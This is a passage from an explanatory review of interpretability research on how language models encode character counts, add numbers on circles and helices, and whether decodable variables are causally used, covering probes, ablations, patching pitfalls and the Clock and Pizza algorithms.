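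cos(ω(k − i))

which is greatest when the line is already full. If the head's weights first turn the count by a further angle ωε, the product becomes

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

and peaks when ε characters remain. The head therefore attends most strongly to the newline shortly before the line ends, whatever the line width is. This would not work if each number lay along a single direction, because the product i·k just keeps growing as the count grows.

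The real curves have more dimensions than a circle, but when Gurnee and colleagues passed the probe directions for counts and widths through the weights of such a "boundary head", each count still lined up with a slightly larger width.

One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain in the line, because the output of the first head examined is about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, so their outputs change most at other distances from the end of the line. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but the sum of three heads' outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in this encoding of the characters remaining.

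#### Deciding whether the next word fits

The last step compares the characters remaining with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, the average activation vectors for these two variables lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so adding the vectors preserves both values. A flat boundary then separates the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't, so a weighted sum is enough to decide. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from the averages, in three dimensions, and applied it to real text. It separated the positions that needed a newline from the others with an AUROC of 0.91.

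Some of the remaining error comes from the labels, which use the length of the token that actually came next, whereas the model has to predict that token. The researchers also say that a flat boundary can't be the whole mechanism, because many words consist of several tokens.

#### Interventions and "visual illusions"

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count encoding first by ablation. When they removed the count's subspace at a single early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. They then replaced the count. At the last two tokens of the aluminum example, in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

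h_new = h − μ(true count) + μ(c)

Making this change within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to switch the predicted line break on or off. The same kind of substitution worked in the two-dimensional subspace that represents the number of characters remaining.

These substitutions test more than the ablation does, because the account predicts which counts should produce a newline. However, they don't separate the effect of the character count from that of the token count. An average over all positions with 60 characters also reflects the typical number of tokens at those positions, so the patch changes both.

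The researchers also noticed that some attention heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to the string "@@" as well. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place from which one might start counting. If these heads help measure the line, then putting "@@" into ordinary prose should disturb the measurement even when the line length stays the same. It did disturb the newline prediction in the aluminum example. The researchers then tried 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. The model had originally given the newline a probability of 0.79, and with most pairs the newline remained its top prediction. A few pairs, mostly related to code, such as ">>" and "}}", disrupted the prediction substantially. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the newline's probability more.

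This is perhaps the most persuasive evidence in the study, because the researchers used the proposed mechanism to predict a surprising failure and then observed it. But it concerns only the counting heads. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles uncertainty in its count.

### The same curve in open models

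Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other groups have looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used 1,000 web documents wrapped to 150 characters. The table gives the accuracy of newline predictions, the R² of the best linear probe for the count, the layer where that probe worked best, and the share of variance in the averages that the first three principal components explain. The accuracies for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 are ranges across each model family.

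| Model | Newline accuracy | Probe R² | Layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |

In the models with high probe scores, the averages again form a smooth curve in order of the count. But three components are usually enough, compared with six in Haiku. The best layer also comes later than in Haiku, where the count was already clear after layer 1. Size doesn't explain which models do well. The largest GPT-2 model predicts newlines correctly 19.7% of the time, while the much smaller Pythia-410m does so 63.8% of the time. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more, especially how much formatted text they contain.

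The probe scores also don't closely track how well the models predict newlines. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer newlines correctly. Gemma-3-4B belongs to a family with good newline accuracy, yet a linear probe recovers its count poorly, so it may encode the count in a way the probe misses or rely on a different variable.

T-Tech's design does not rule out the second possibility. Every line was about 150 characters wide, so the number of characters so far and the number remaining always had nearly the same sum, and a linear probe that recovers one also recovers the other. Gurnee and colleagues could tell the two apart because their lines had many different widths. The single width may also have shaped the curve, which in the stronger models makes one full turn about every 155 characters, close to the length of a line.

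In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Their best probe was also at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86 against T-Tech's 0.791, and three components captured 96.8% of the variance. Unlike T-Tech, they also intervened. Removing the three components made the predicted line breaks miss the target width by much more, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

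Todd and colleagues then tested whether bringing the curve closer to an ideal helix would improve the model. Llama's predicted line breaks missed the target by 13.5 characters on average. They trained one copy of the model on the task itself, which reduced the error to 4.6 characters. They trained a second copy only to bring its average activations at layer 5 closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its predictions, and its error fell to 7.3 characters. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the count's subspace in the original model, 73% in the first copy and 93% in the second.

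Patching supported the helix less strongly than this result seems to. Patching the cleaner helix from either copy into the original model only reduced the error from 13.5 to 12.9, so training on the helix must have changed something else. Patching a different low-dimensional subspace, or later layers, recovered much of the improvement. The ablation had shown that the model needs the activity in the count's subspace, but noise in that subspace at layer 5 evidently accounts for only a small part of its errors.

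### When the curve forms during training

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, presented at ICML 2026) tracks the curve through training. A small transformer learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text of a single fixed width. Its predictions were poor at first, then became accurate at about the same time as a curve ordered by character count emerged.

Early in training, removing the subspace that encodes the count had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a newline. The encoding and its influence on the output grew together, which is better evidence that they are connected than ablating only the finished model would provide.

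Chaudhari interprets the change as an escape from a saddle point, a nearly flat region of the loss from which some directions lead downhill. Two observations support this. The attention weights changed mainly along a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards in one direction. Starting from smaller weights delayed the transition.

A model's predictions can improve suddenly without any one component changing suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which many attention heads gradually learn to continue repeated patterns, and their combined contributions sharply change the model's performance. Many heads also contribute to the count in Haiku.

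### Adding numbers by turning circles

For line breaking, researchers were able to trace the comparison between character count and line width to the weights of particular attention heads. For addition, they have found the variables before and after the operation, but it is less clear how the model gets from one to the other.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the sums, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. All three have between six and eight billion parameters and treat each number in these sums, including the answer, as a single token.

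A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations showed strong periodic components with periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because our number system is decimal, and a straight line. Their formula for the activation at the token for a number a is

h(a) ≈ c·a + Σ_T [p_T cos(2πa/T) + q_T sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10, 100

where c, p_T and q_T are vectors that they fitted to the activations. They call this a generalised helix. It has nine terms, and a number's position on the circle with period 10 depends only on its last digit.

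To see whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, patched in a fitted vector for the original first number, and measured how much the score of the original answer increased. The table shows the increase at the best layer for each kind of vector:

| Patched-in vector | Increase in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The full activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
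| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| Principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix worked better than the same number of principal components, even though those capture as much variance as possible, so it seems to pick out the part of the activation that matters for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so its nine terms can't fit just any data. Removing the helix from the activations did roughly as much damage as removing the entire activations. The helix did worse than principal components on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model stores about a number.

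#### The proposed algorithm

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. For 17 + 25 with period 10, the two numbers are at 252° and 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position of numbers ending in 2. With period 100, the two numbers are at 61.2° and 90°, which add up to 151.2°, the position of 42.

The circles complement each other. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a little noise could turn 17 into 16 or 18. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a later account of addition over sets of circles, points out that the circle for odd and even numbers helps to tell neighbours apart. The straight line is also needed because all four periods divide 100, so 42 and 142 have the same position on every circle.

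Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure the "Clock" algorithm and describe how it runs through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching supports this outline. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b replaced the last token's activity better than 27 principal components did. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the effect of all heads. Of those 20, eleven mainly carried a and b, five carried a + b to the output, and four did some of both. The inputs to individual MLP neurons rose and fell with a, b and a + b, mostly with the same four periods. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75%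 of the accuracy it had with the actual inputs.

The missing part is the rotation itself. Adding the vectors for a and b doesn't produce the vector for a + b on a circle. Instead, the model would need something like

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb)

which multiplies values of a by values of b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use such identities, but they could not isolate this computation. What they established is that helices for a and b go in and a helix for a + b comes out. An MLP that had memorised where to place the answer for each pair of numbers would produce the same helix, and small networks trained on modular addition are known to reach the same kind of output by different routes. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, so the Clock may be only one of several methods that Llama uses.

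Todd and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on a related task, asking questions such as which month comes four months after June. Earlier research had found that the model answers them with ordinary base-10 addition, treating June as 6. It was always right when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of the time over all sums up to 96. Training it to place the starting month and the number of months on cleaner circles, again without scoring its answers, raised this to 73.3%. Patching the cleaner circles into the original model gave only 37.3%, so, as with line breaking, cleaning up the known encoding wasn't enough on its own. Patching the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement.

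### One algorithm or many rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a single procedure. Individual neurons carry out the rules. For example, one neuron in layer 30 mainly raises the score of the number 5. The paper classifies it as responding to results between 4 and 6 and to results with a certain digit pattern.

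This conflicts less with the helix than it first appears. Suppose a neuron's input follows the wave

cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10)

and the neuron becomes active only when the input is high. It will then respond to sums that end in 5, and perhaps to those that end in 4 or 6. A researcher who looks at the neuron's output will see a rule about last digits, while one who fits its input will see part of a circle. A slower wave could look like a rule about the size of the result in the same way.

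The two accounts explain different things. The helix explains why a few fitted waves can replace a number's whole activation, and why the same periods recur across three models. The heuristics explain what single neurons contribute to particular answers, which is missing from the Clock account. Either account could explain GPT-J's many mistakes, the Clock as noise in the angles and the heuristics as rules that favour different answers.

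An intervention could help distinguish angle addition from rules that respond to particular pairs of digits. A researcher could rotate a forward by 18° on the circle with period 10, half the distance between adjacent digits, and rotate b back by the same amount. If the model adds angles, the answer should stay the same. Rules for particular pairs give no reason to expect this, since neither number would be at the position of a real digit.

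Findings also differ on which parts of the network compute the sum. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer from slow waves, while attention layers determine details such as whether it is even or odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention mostly moved the numbers into place and that MLPs built the answer on all the circles. The difference may come partly from the models, since the earlier study mainly analysed a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for addition.

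*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) studies addition in GPT-NeoX-20B by applying the model's final step, which converts activations into predicted tokens, to the residual stream after each module. For larger sums, the correct answer began to appear around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only in layer 44, the last layer. Small sums settled earlier, around layers 32 to 34. The two numbers being added sometimes appeared as top predictions after attention modules, but never after MLPs. In 64% of cases, only one of the two appeared.

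Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats the visible number as an argument and gradually transforms the other, less explicitly encoded number. Another explanation is that their decoder can read only one of the formats. It is fixed and fits the last layer, so it can miss a number that earlier layers encode differently. In GPT-J, for example, the helix for a + b is largely complete by layer 18, but later MLPs still have to convert it into an output token. A decoder for output tokens would therefore make the addition seem to happen later than it did. The method shows when the answer becomes readable as a token, but doesn't establish when or how the model computed it.

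### Describing a stack of layers in words

Each of these studies took considerable effort for a single task, and the researchers had to find or choose the variables themselves. Some researchers have tried to automate this work by training a language model to describe another model's activity. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* introduces a natural language transcoder. One language model describes the difference between the residual stream before and after a stack of layers, and a second tries to reconstruct that difference from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have contained much of the relevant information.

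Hao applied the method to all 24 layers of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. He first trained both parts on descriptions written by a teacher model, which saw the original text and the tokens whose scores rose or fell. Then he trained them together to improve the reconstruction. On 5,000 new examples, the share of variance they reconstructed rose from 12% to 50%. The reconstructed activity led to the same top prediction as the original in 29.5% of cases.

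Hao also checked 100 descriptions by hand. He asked whether the predicted continuation was plausible in context, and whether the description correctly identified which tokens the layers had made more or less likely. 48 descriptions passed the first check and 48 passed the second, but only 20 passed both, and 24 passed neither.

The descriptions were better for texts with few reasonable continuations, such as "of" after "ranks", and for texts that kept returning to one topic. For dates, numbers and names, the descriptions often got the general category right but the details wrong. A description might say that a date comes next but give the wrong one. Hao attributes some of these errors to the describing model receiving only the difference vector, since different texts can produce similar vectors.

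A larger describing model, such as the seven-billion-parameter one Hao plans to try, might be more precise but wouldn't remove the method's main limitation. The difference between the first and last layer combines the effects of everything the layers did, and a second model can reconstruct it from a list of the tokens that became more likely. For the sum 17 + 25, the description "makes 42 more likely" could earn a high score whether the layers found the answer by rotating circles or by combining dozens of rules.

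## Whether the network uses what can be decoded

Researchers can make three claims about a variable such as the number of characters in a line. The variable is decodable if a decoder recovers it from the activations on new inputs. It is causally relevant if changing the activity that encodes it changes the output. It has a particular causal role if changing its value changes both the intermediate quantities and the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. For example, if a network compares the character count with the line width, replacing a count of 42 with a count of 20 should remove a predicted line break. An intervention that only made the network's predictions worse would show that the count is causally relevant, but not that it has this role.

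Hu and colleagues order these claims with two of their five principles, which distinguish represented information from used information, and causal relevance from causal role. They illustrate the first distinction with human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise the object.

The use assumption requires that a decoded variable be causally relevant, and the operation assumption also requires that it play the right causal role. The line-breaking studies tested for both by removing and replacing the count. Similar tests on a network that converts numbers to other bases showed that the network did not use a variable that had looked central, even though the variable could be decoded.

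### Extracting a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers on a task with a known formula. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at 0. It has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

y = ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For example, 255 in base 16 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15 and the digit at position 2 is 0. The formula gives the digit at position 1 by dividing 255 by 16 (about 15.94), rounding down to 15, and taking the remainder after division by 16, which is 15.

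The formula suggests a four-step algorithm: compute the power B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder. One can probe for the result of each step. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random starts, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that did not occur in training.

Linear probes then recovered every intermediate result. At the position of D in the prompt, they decoded B^D after layer 0 with an R² of 1.00, and the quotient N/B^D after layer 2 with an R² of 0.96. The final digit was easiest to decode at an output position after layer 9, with an R² of 0.94. Regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.25, 0.50 and 0.33 for the same three targets. The order of these layers also matches the order of steps in the formula, so a researcher relying on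 decoding alone could reasonably conclude that the network follows the formula.

Probes also recovered much of the quotient from untrained networks, an early sign that a network may not use what probes can decode from it. At the D position, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score.

The researchers first tested whether the output positions read the quotient from the D position by blocking their attention to it at selected layers. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35.06%. The networks therefore depend mostly on what the output positions read in the early layers. This could still include the quotient, which was already highly decodable in those layers.

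The decisive test of this route used a source prompt and a donor prompt that differed only in N, B or D. During the source run, the researchers replaced the key and value vectors that output positions read from the D position with those from the donor run. They did this at every layer, but left the residual stream at the D position and everything the output positions read from elsewhere unchanged.

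Suppose the source prompt asks for digit 1 of 255 in base 16. If the output positions read the rounded quotient from the D position and then take the remainder themselves, the patch should change the answer whichever input differs. The table compares this prediction, for three example donors, with the results over all the prompts tested:

| Donor prompt | Donor's rounded quotient | Predicted answer | Actual result for donors of this kind |
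|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100, B = 16, D = 1 | 6 | 6 | Source answer in 100% of cases |
| N = 255, B = 10, D = 1 | 25 | 25 mod 16 = 9 | Source answer in 100% of cases |
| N = 255, B = 16, D = 2 | 0 | 0 | Donor answer in 99.84% of cases |

Only the donor's D made a difference. The quotient depends on all three inputs, so the output positions can't be reading it through this route. The encoding assumption holds at the D position, where the quotient is linearly encoded, but the use assumption fails for the route from there to the output.

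A search for a small set of attention connections sufficient for the task gave a similar result. With about a fifth of the candidate connections, the networks still answered correctly 93.4% of the time, and N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes.

Darade and Thorat leave open the possibility that the networks follow the formula. They patched one route and did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the division and the remainder may take place there. Their search doesn't show that the connections it found are the only ones that would work. They suggest that the quotient may appear at the D position as a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a transformation that the output positions need may produce related quantities at positions where the network doesn't use them.

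### Matching brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) report a similar gap in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, but their evidence is harder to interpret. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on sequences of correctly nested brackets. The depth at each symbol is the number of brackets still open after it, so the depths in ([{}]) are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. To predict a closing bracket, the network needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. It might also track the depth, or the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs.

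Linear probes' predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The distance probe's R² was −0.17, worse than always guessing the mean, so it did little more than rank distances roughly in order. Both correlations fell on longer or more deeply nested sequences but stayed positive.

Sharma and colleagues then removed the probes' directions from the residual stream. On four harder versions of the task, removing depth had no effect on accuracy. In the basic version, removing an eight-dimensional subspace for distance lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random dimensions lowered it by 48.5 points. By contrast, blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

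This suggests that the network finds the matching bracket by attention and doesn't need depth or distance. But the researchers also removed the probe directions from the queries and keys that the second layer uses to compute attention. The share of attention on the matching bracket, normally above 0.98, then fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that attention probably uses the decoded geometry.

The two results may differ because of where the directions were ablated. The researchers fitted the probes after the last layer, and their description suggests that they also removed the directions from the residual stream there. By then attention has already found the bracket, so the ablation could only have affected the final prediction. However, they do not report ablating random directions in the queries and keys for comparison, and removing up to half of the 64 dimensions might disturb attention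 whatever those dimensions encode.

Another of their results shows that a network may use a variable in the residual stream even if ablating a probe's directions there does little damage. A probe on the residual stream identified the type of the most recent open bracket with 100% accuracy, yet removing its directions did much less damage than blocking the attention link. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that the network uses the variable in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. However, attention affects the prediction only by adding its output to the residual stream, so the bracket type must be encoded there in some form that survived the ablation. This is possible since removing a probe's filter can leave much of the encoding's pattern intact.

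The base-digit experiment avoids this problem because it replaced everything that passed along the route, so the conclusion that the output positions do not read the quotient there doesn't depend on finding the right directions.

### Swapping a concept partway through a question

In other cases, changing a decoded variable changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. Much of this evidence comes from two-hop questions, in which the model has to work out an unstated concept before it can answer. For example, a model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has to get from webs to spiders, and from spiders to the number 8.

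Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such concepts in Anthropic's Claude models with a decoder called the Jacobian lens, which needs no labelled examples. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's residual stream at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction v for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce "spider" at that position or a later one.

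On the question about webs, "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model used it, the researchers exchanged it for "ant". They measured the coordinates c of the activation h along the directions for the two words, swapped the two coordinates to get c′, and changed the activation to

h_new = h + V(c′ − c)

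where the columns of V are the two directions. Everything perpendicular to both directions stays the same. The model's top prediction changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

This tests whether the concept plays a causal role, because the hypothesis predicts which wrong answer should appear. The swap produced the predicted answer on 54% of 50 two-hop questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

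The swap might also have worked because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", so that exchanging "spider" for "ant" inserted part of the answer. If so, swapping the concept should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer directly. But the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

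The lens also decoded both intermediate results of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Opus 4.5. Its top-ranked value was first 21, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. Patching confirmed that the depths where these values appeared were the ones that mattered for the calculation. Unlike in base-digit extraction, the decoded values appeared in the order in which the model used them.

#### Much of the decodable activity has little effect

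These experiments also support part of the case against relying on decoding. The researchers built a second probe for each unstated concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, without using the lens. They then split the probe's direction into a part that 25 lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, and only 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original value. A decoder chosen to capture as much variance as possible could therefore read mostly activity that has little effect on the answer.

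Whether the model used what could be decoded also depended on the task. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the lens showed the name of the language about equally often in both kinds of task. A successful swap in one task therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same encoding in another.

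The lens can also miss a variable that the model uses. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude 3.5 Haiku has been shown to use a character count to break lines, so the newer models probably do too, with an encoding that the lens doesn't read.

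#### The same test with images

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, ran similar tests on models that process both images and text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B the Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital. Swapping the directions for "Canada" and "Australia" did not change the answer from Ottawa. But the answer changed to Canberra when they replaced the activity along 25 directions for each country with activity from a run on the Australian flag.

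The choice of directions mattered more than their number. Sets of about eight directions for different forms of a country's name redirected fewer than half of the answers. Five directions chosen to reconstruct how the country's activations differed from those of other countries redirected nearly all of them. A researcher who had tested only the directions for the name could have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the country to find the capital.

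However, a broader replacement is more likely to insert part of the answer. Huang and Wang left out directions for the capitals' names, but other directions may overlap with them. They also edited every layer of the model's language component, including layers where the model may already have found the capital. The comparison of depths in the Claude experiments addresses this objection more directly.

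Huang and Wang also tested whether the country's encoding was sufficient and necessary for the model's answers. The model answered the same questions wrongly when given a plain grey image instead of the flag. Inserting activity from the flag run, using 35 directions, restored about 85% of the correct answers. They then replaced the same activity in the flag run with activity from the grey-image run. Most of the original answers survived, so the encoding was both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases. Other activity probably also supported the surviving answers. Necessity also fell with model size in all three model families they tested, so an encoding that can change the answer may be only one of several that normally contribute to it.

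### When the model can use an answer

A variable can also become decodable well before the network can use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in language models that predict the output of short Python programs. The correct output was always a single digit, and they tested the activation at the last prompt token after every layer.

They measured availability, which is whether a linear probe can recover the right digit, and readiness, which is whether the model's own remaining layers can. To measure readiness, they ran the model on a second prompt that contained the question but not the program, replaced the activation at its last token with the one from the original run, and let the remaining layers continue. The question alone can make some digits more likely, so they subtracted the scores the model produced on the second prompt without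 the replacement.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first succeeded an average of 10.7 layers before the first layer where both tests succeeded, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42%. A researcher who relied on the probe would conclude too early that the model had the answer, long before its later layers could read it from that activation. The GPT-NeoX addition study may have the opposite error, with a decoder suited to the last layer making the answer appear too late.

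The size of the delay is uncertain. With ten possible digits, even a probe that has found nothing will sometimes be right by chance, so counting from the first success makes availability look earlier than it is. Chen and colleagues found similar results when they required success in two or three consecutive layers, although a chance success can repeat across neighbouring layers because their activations are similar. The readiness test may also be too strict, because later layers in the original run can still attend to the program and may be able to use an activation that is not enough on its own.

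Interventions provide better evidence that the distinction matters. For some programs, the probe found the correct digit but the readiness test never succeeded, and the later layers didn't settle on any digit. When the researchers inserted the activation from the first layer where the probe was right into the last few layers, this recovered the correct answer for 22–38% of these programs, depending on the task. The activation therefore contained information that could have produced the right answer, but the model's normal computation didn't use it.

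Other programs passed both tests at some layer but still ended with a wrong answer. Reinserting the earlier activation at a later layer corrected 47.8% of these. The share of such failures rose from 25.4% to 47.5% as arithmetic programs grew from two steps to four. Deeper chains of function calls mostly caused the other kind of failure, in which the answer was available but never became ready. Its share rose from 19.1% to 57.4% as the depth increased from one call to three.

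The researchers also compared loops with programs that wrote out the same steps one by one. The answer became available at similar layers in both versions but became ready more often in the loops. For programs that updated two interacting variables, the researchers copied the outputs of two late MLPs from the loop version into the written-out version. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's score, compared with 29.5% for outputs copied from an unrelated program, but it corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. The late MLPs therefore affect that score, but this experiment doesn't show what they compute.

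### How interventions can mislead

The evidence that a network uses a variable comes from interventions, which can also mislead. One problem is self-repair. Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found that after they removed attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensated, by amounts that varied across inputs. If removing a variable lowers accuracy by only two points, the variable may matter little, or it may matter a great deal while other components compensate for its loss.

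A component can look unimportant if the network has a second route for the same information, even without any repair. Sharma and colleagues also trained four small transformers to match a verb with its subject. In three of them, blocking the attention link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also passed information about the subject through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both routes.

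Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for the base-digit result. If the output positions had read the quotient there, some backup would have had to compensate perfectly for every donor with a different N or B in all three networks, but fail almost every time for donors with a different D.

Ablation can exaggerate a component's importance too. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song, but the song recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disturbed the regions downstream. Similarly, ablating part of an artificial network may disrupt it because later layers receive activity unlike any they received in training.

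Patching can also produce unfamiliar activity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range, and mentions experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. The paper argues that whether this is harmful depends on the claim being made. How the change comes about may not matter if the researcher only wants to steer the output, but if the goal is to learn how the network normally computes the output, the change must not work through a mechanism that is normally inactive.

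Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can succeed in this way, through a dormant pathway. Suppose that at some site unit 1 holds a variable x, either −1 or 1, but unit 1 has no effect on later layers. Unit 2 is zero on every ordinary input but would affect later layers if it became active. The network gets x from somewhere else.

A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The base input has x = −1 and activations (−1, 0), and the source input has x = 1 and activations (1, 0). Replacing the base's component along the diagonal with the source's gives

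(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Unit 2 is now active, which affects later layers and may change the output as if x had changed. The diagonal passes the test because it combines a unit that varies with x and a unit that affects the output, although neither unit does both. Methods such as distributed alignment search select directions by their effect on the output, so they could identify this direction as the encoding of x.

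*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues, replying to Makelov and colleagues, questioned how common dormant pathways are in practice. The example requires an odd arrangement in which later layers respond to activity that ordinary inputs never produce. It proves that a successful patch can mislead, but gives no reason to dismiss successful patches in general.

Researchers can also check for the problem by comparing a subspace patch with a patch of the whole site. In the example, replacing both units with their source values gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the output because unit 2 stays at zero. A subspace patch is therefore suspicious if it changes the output more than a whole-site patch does. Huang and Wang's results do not show this warning sign, because replacing the whole activation produced the target answer every time. Researchers can also check whether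 the patched activation, here (0, 1), resembles any that occur on ordinary inputs. One proposed remedy trains interventions to stay closer to such activations, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* objects that this reduces the overall distance without targeting the harmful part.

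## Whether a known encoding settles the operation

Decoded values can fit more than one operation, even when a researcher knows how a network encodes two numbers, has confirmed that later layers use this encoding, and can decode it wherever it appears. The best-studied example is modular addition. Researchers agree that many small networks place the numbers on circles, but since 2023 they have disagreed about what the networks do next.

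### Two ways to add on a circle

Numbers modulo 12 can be placed 30° apart on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so 3 lies at 90° and 5 at 150°. Adding these angles gives 240°, the position of 8. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 and concluded that it adds angles in this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed this method, called the Clock algorithm, for larger language models.

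*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative called the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two vectors instead of adding their angles. The average of the vectors for 3 and 5 points towards 120° and has length 0.87, and doubling that angle gives 240° again. The numbers 9 and 11 also add up to 8 on the clock face. Their average points towards 300°, and doubling that gives 600°, or 240°. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the average is on.

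The two algorithms need different machinery. The Clock has to multiply values of a by values of b, whereas the Pizza can work with sums and absolute values. Networks can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If the average is (x, y), the example circuit that Zhong and colleagues give computes the two numbers

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

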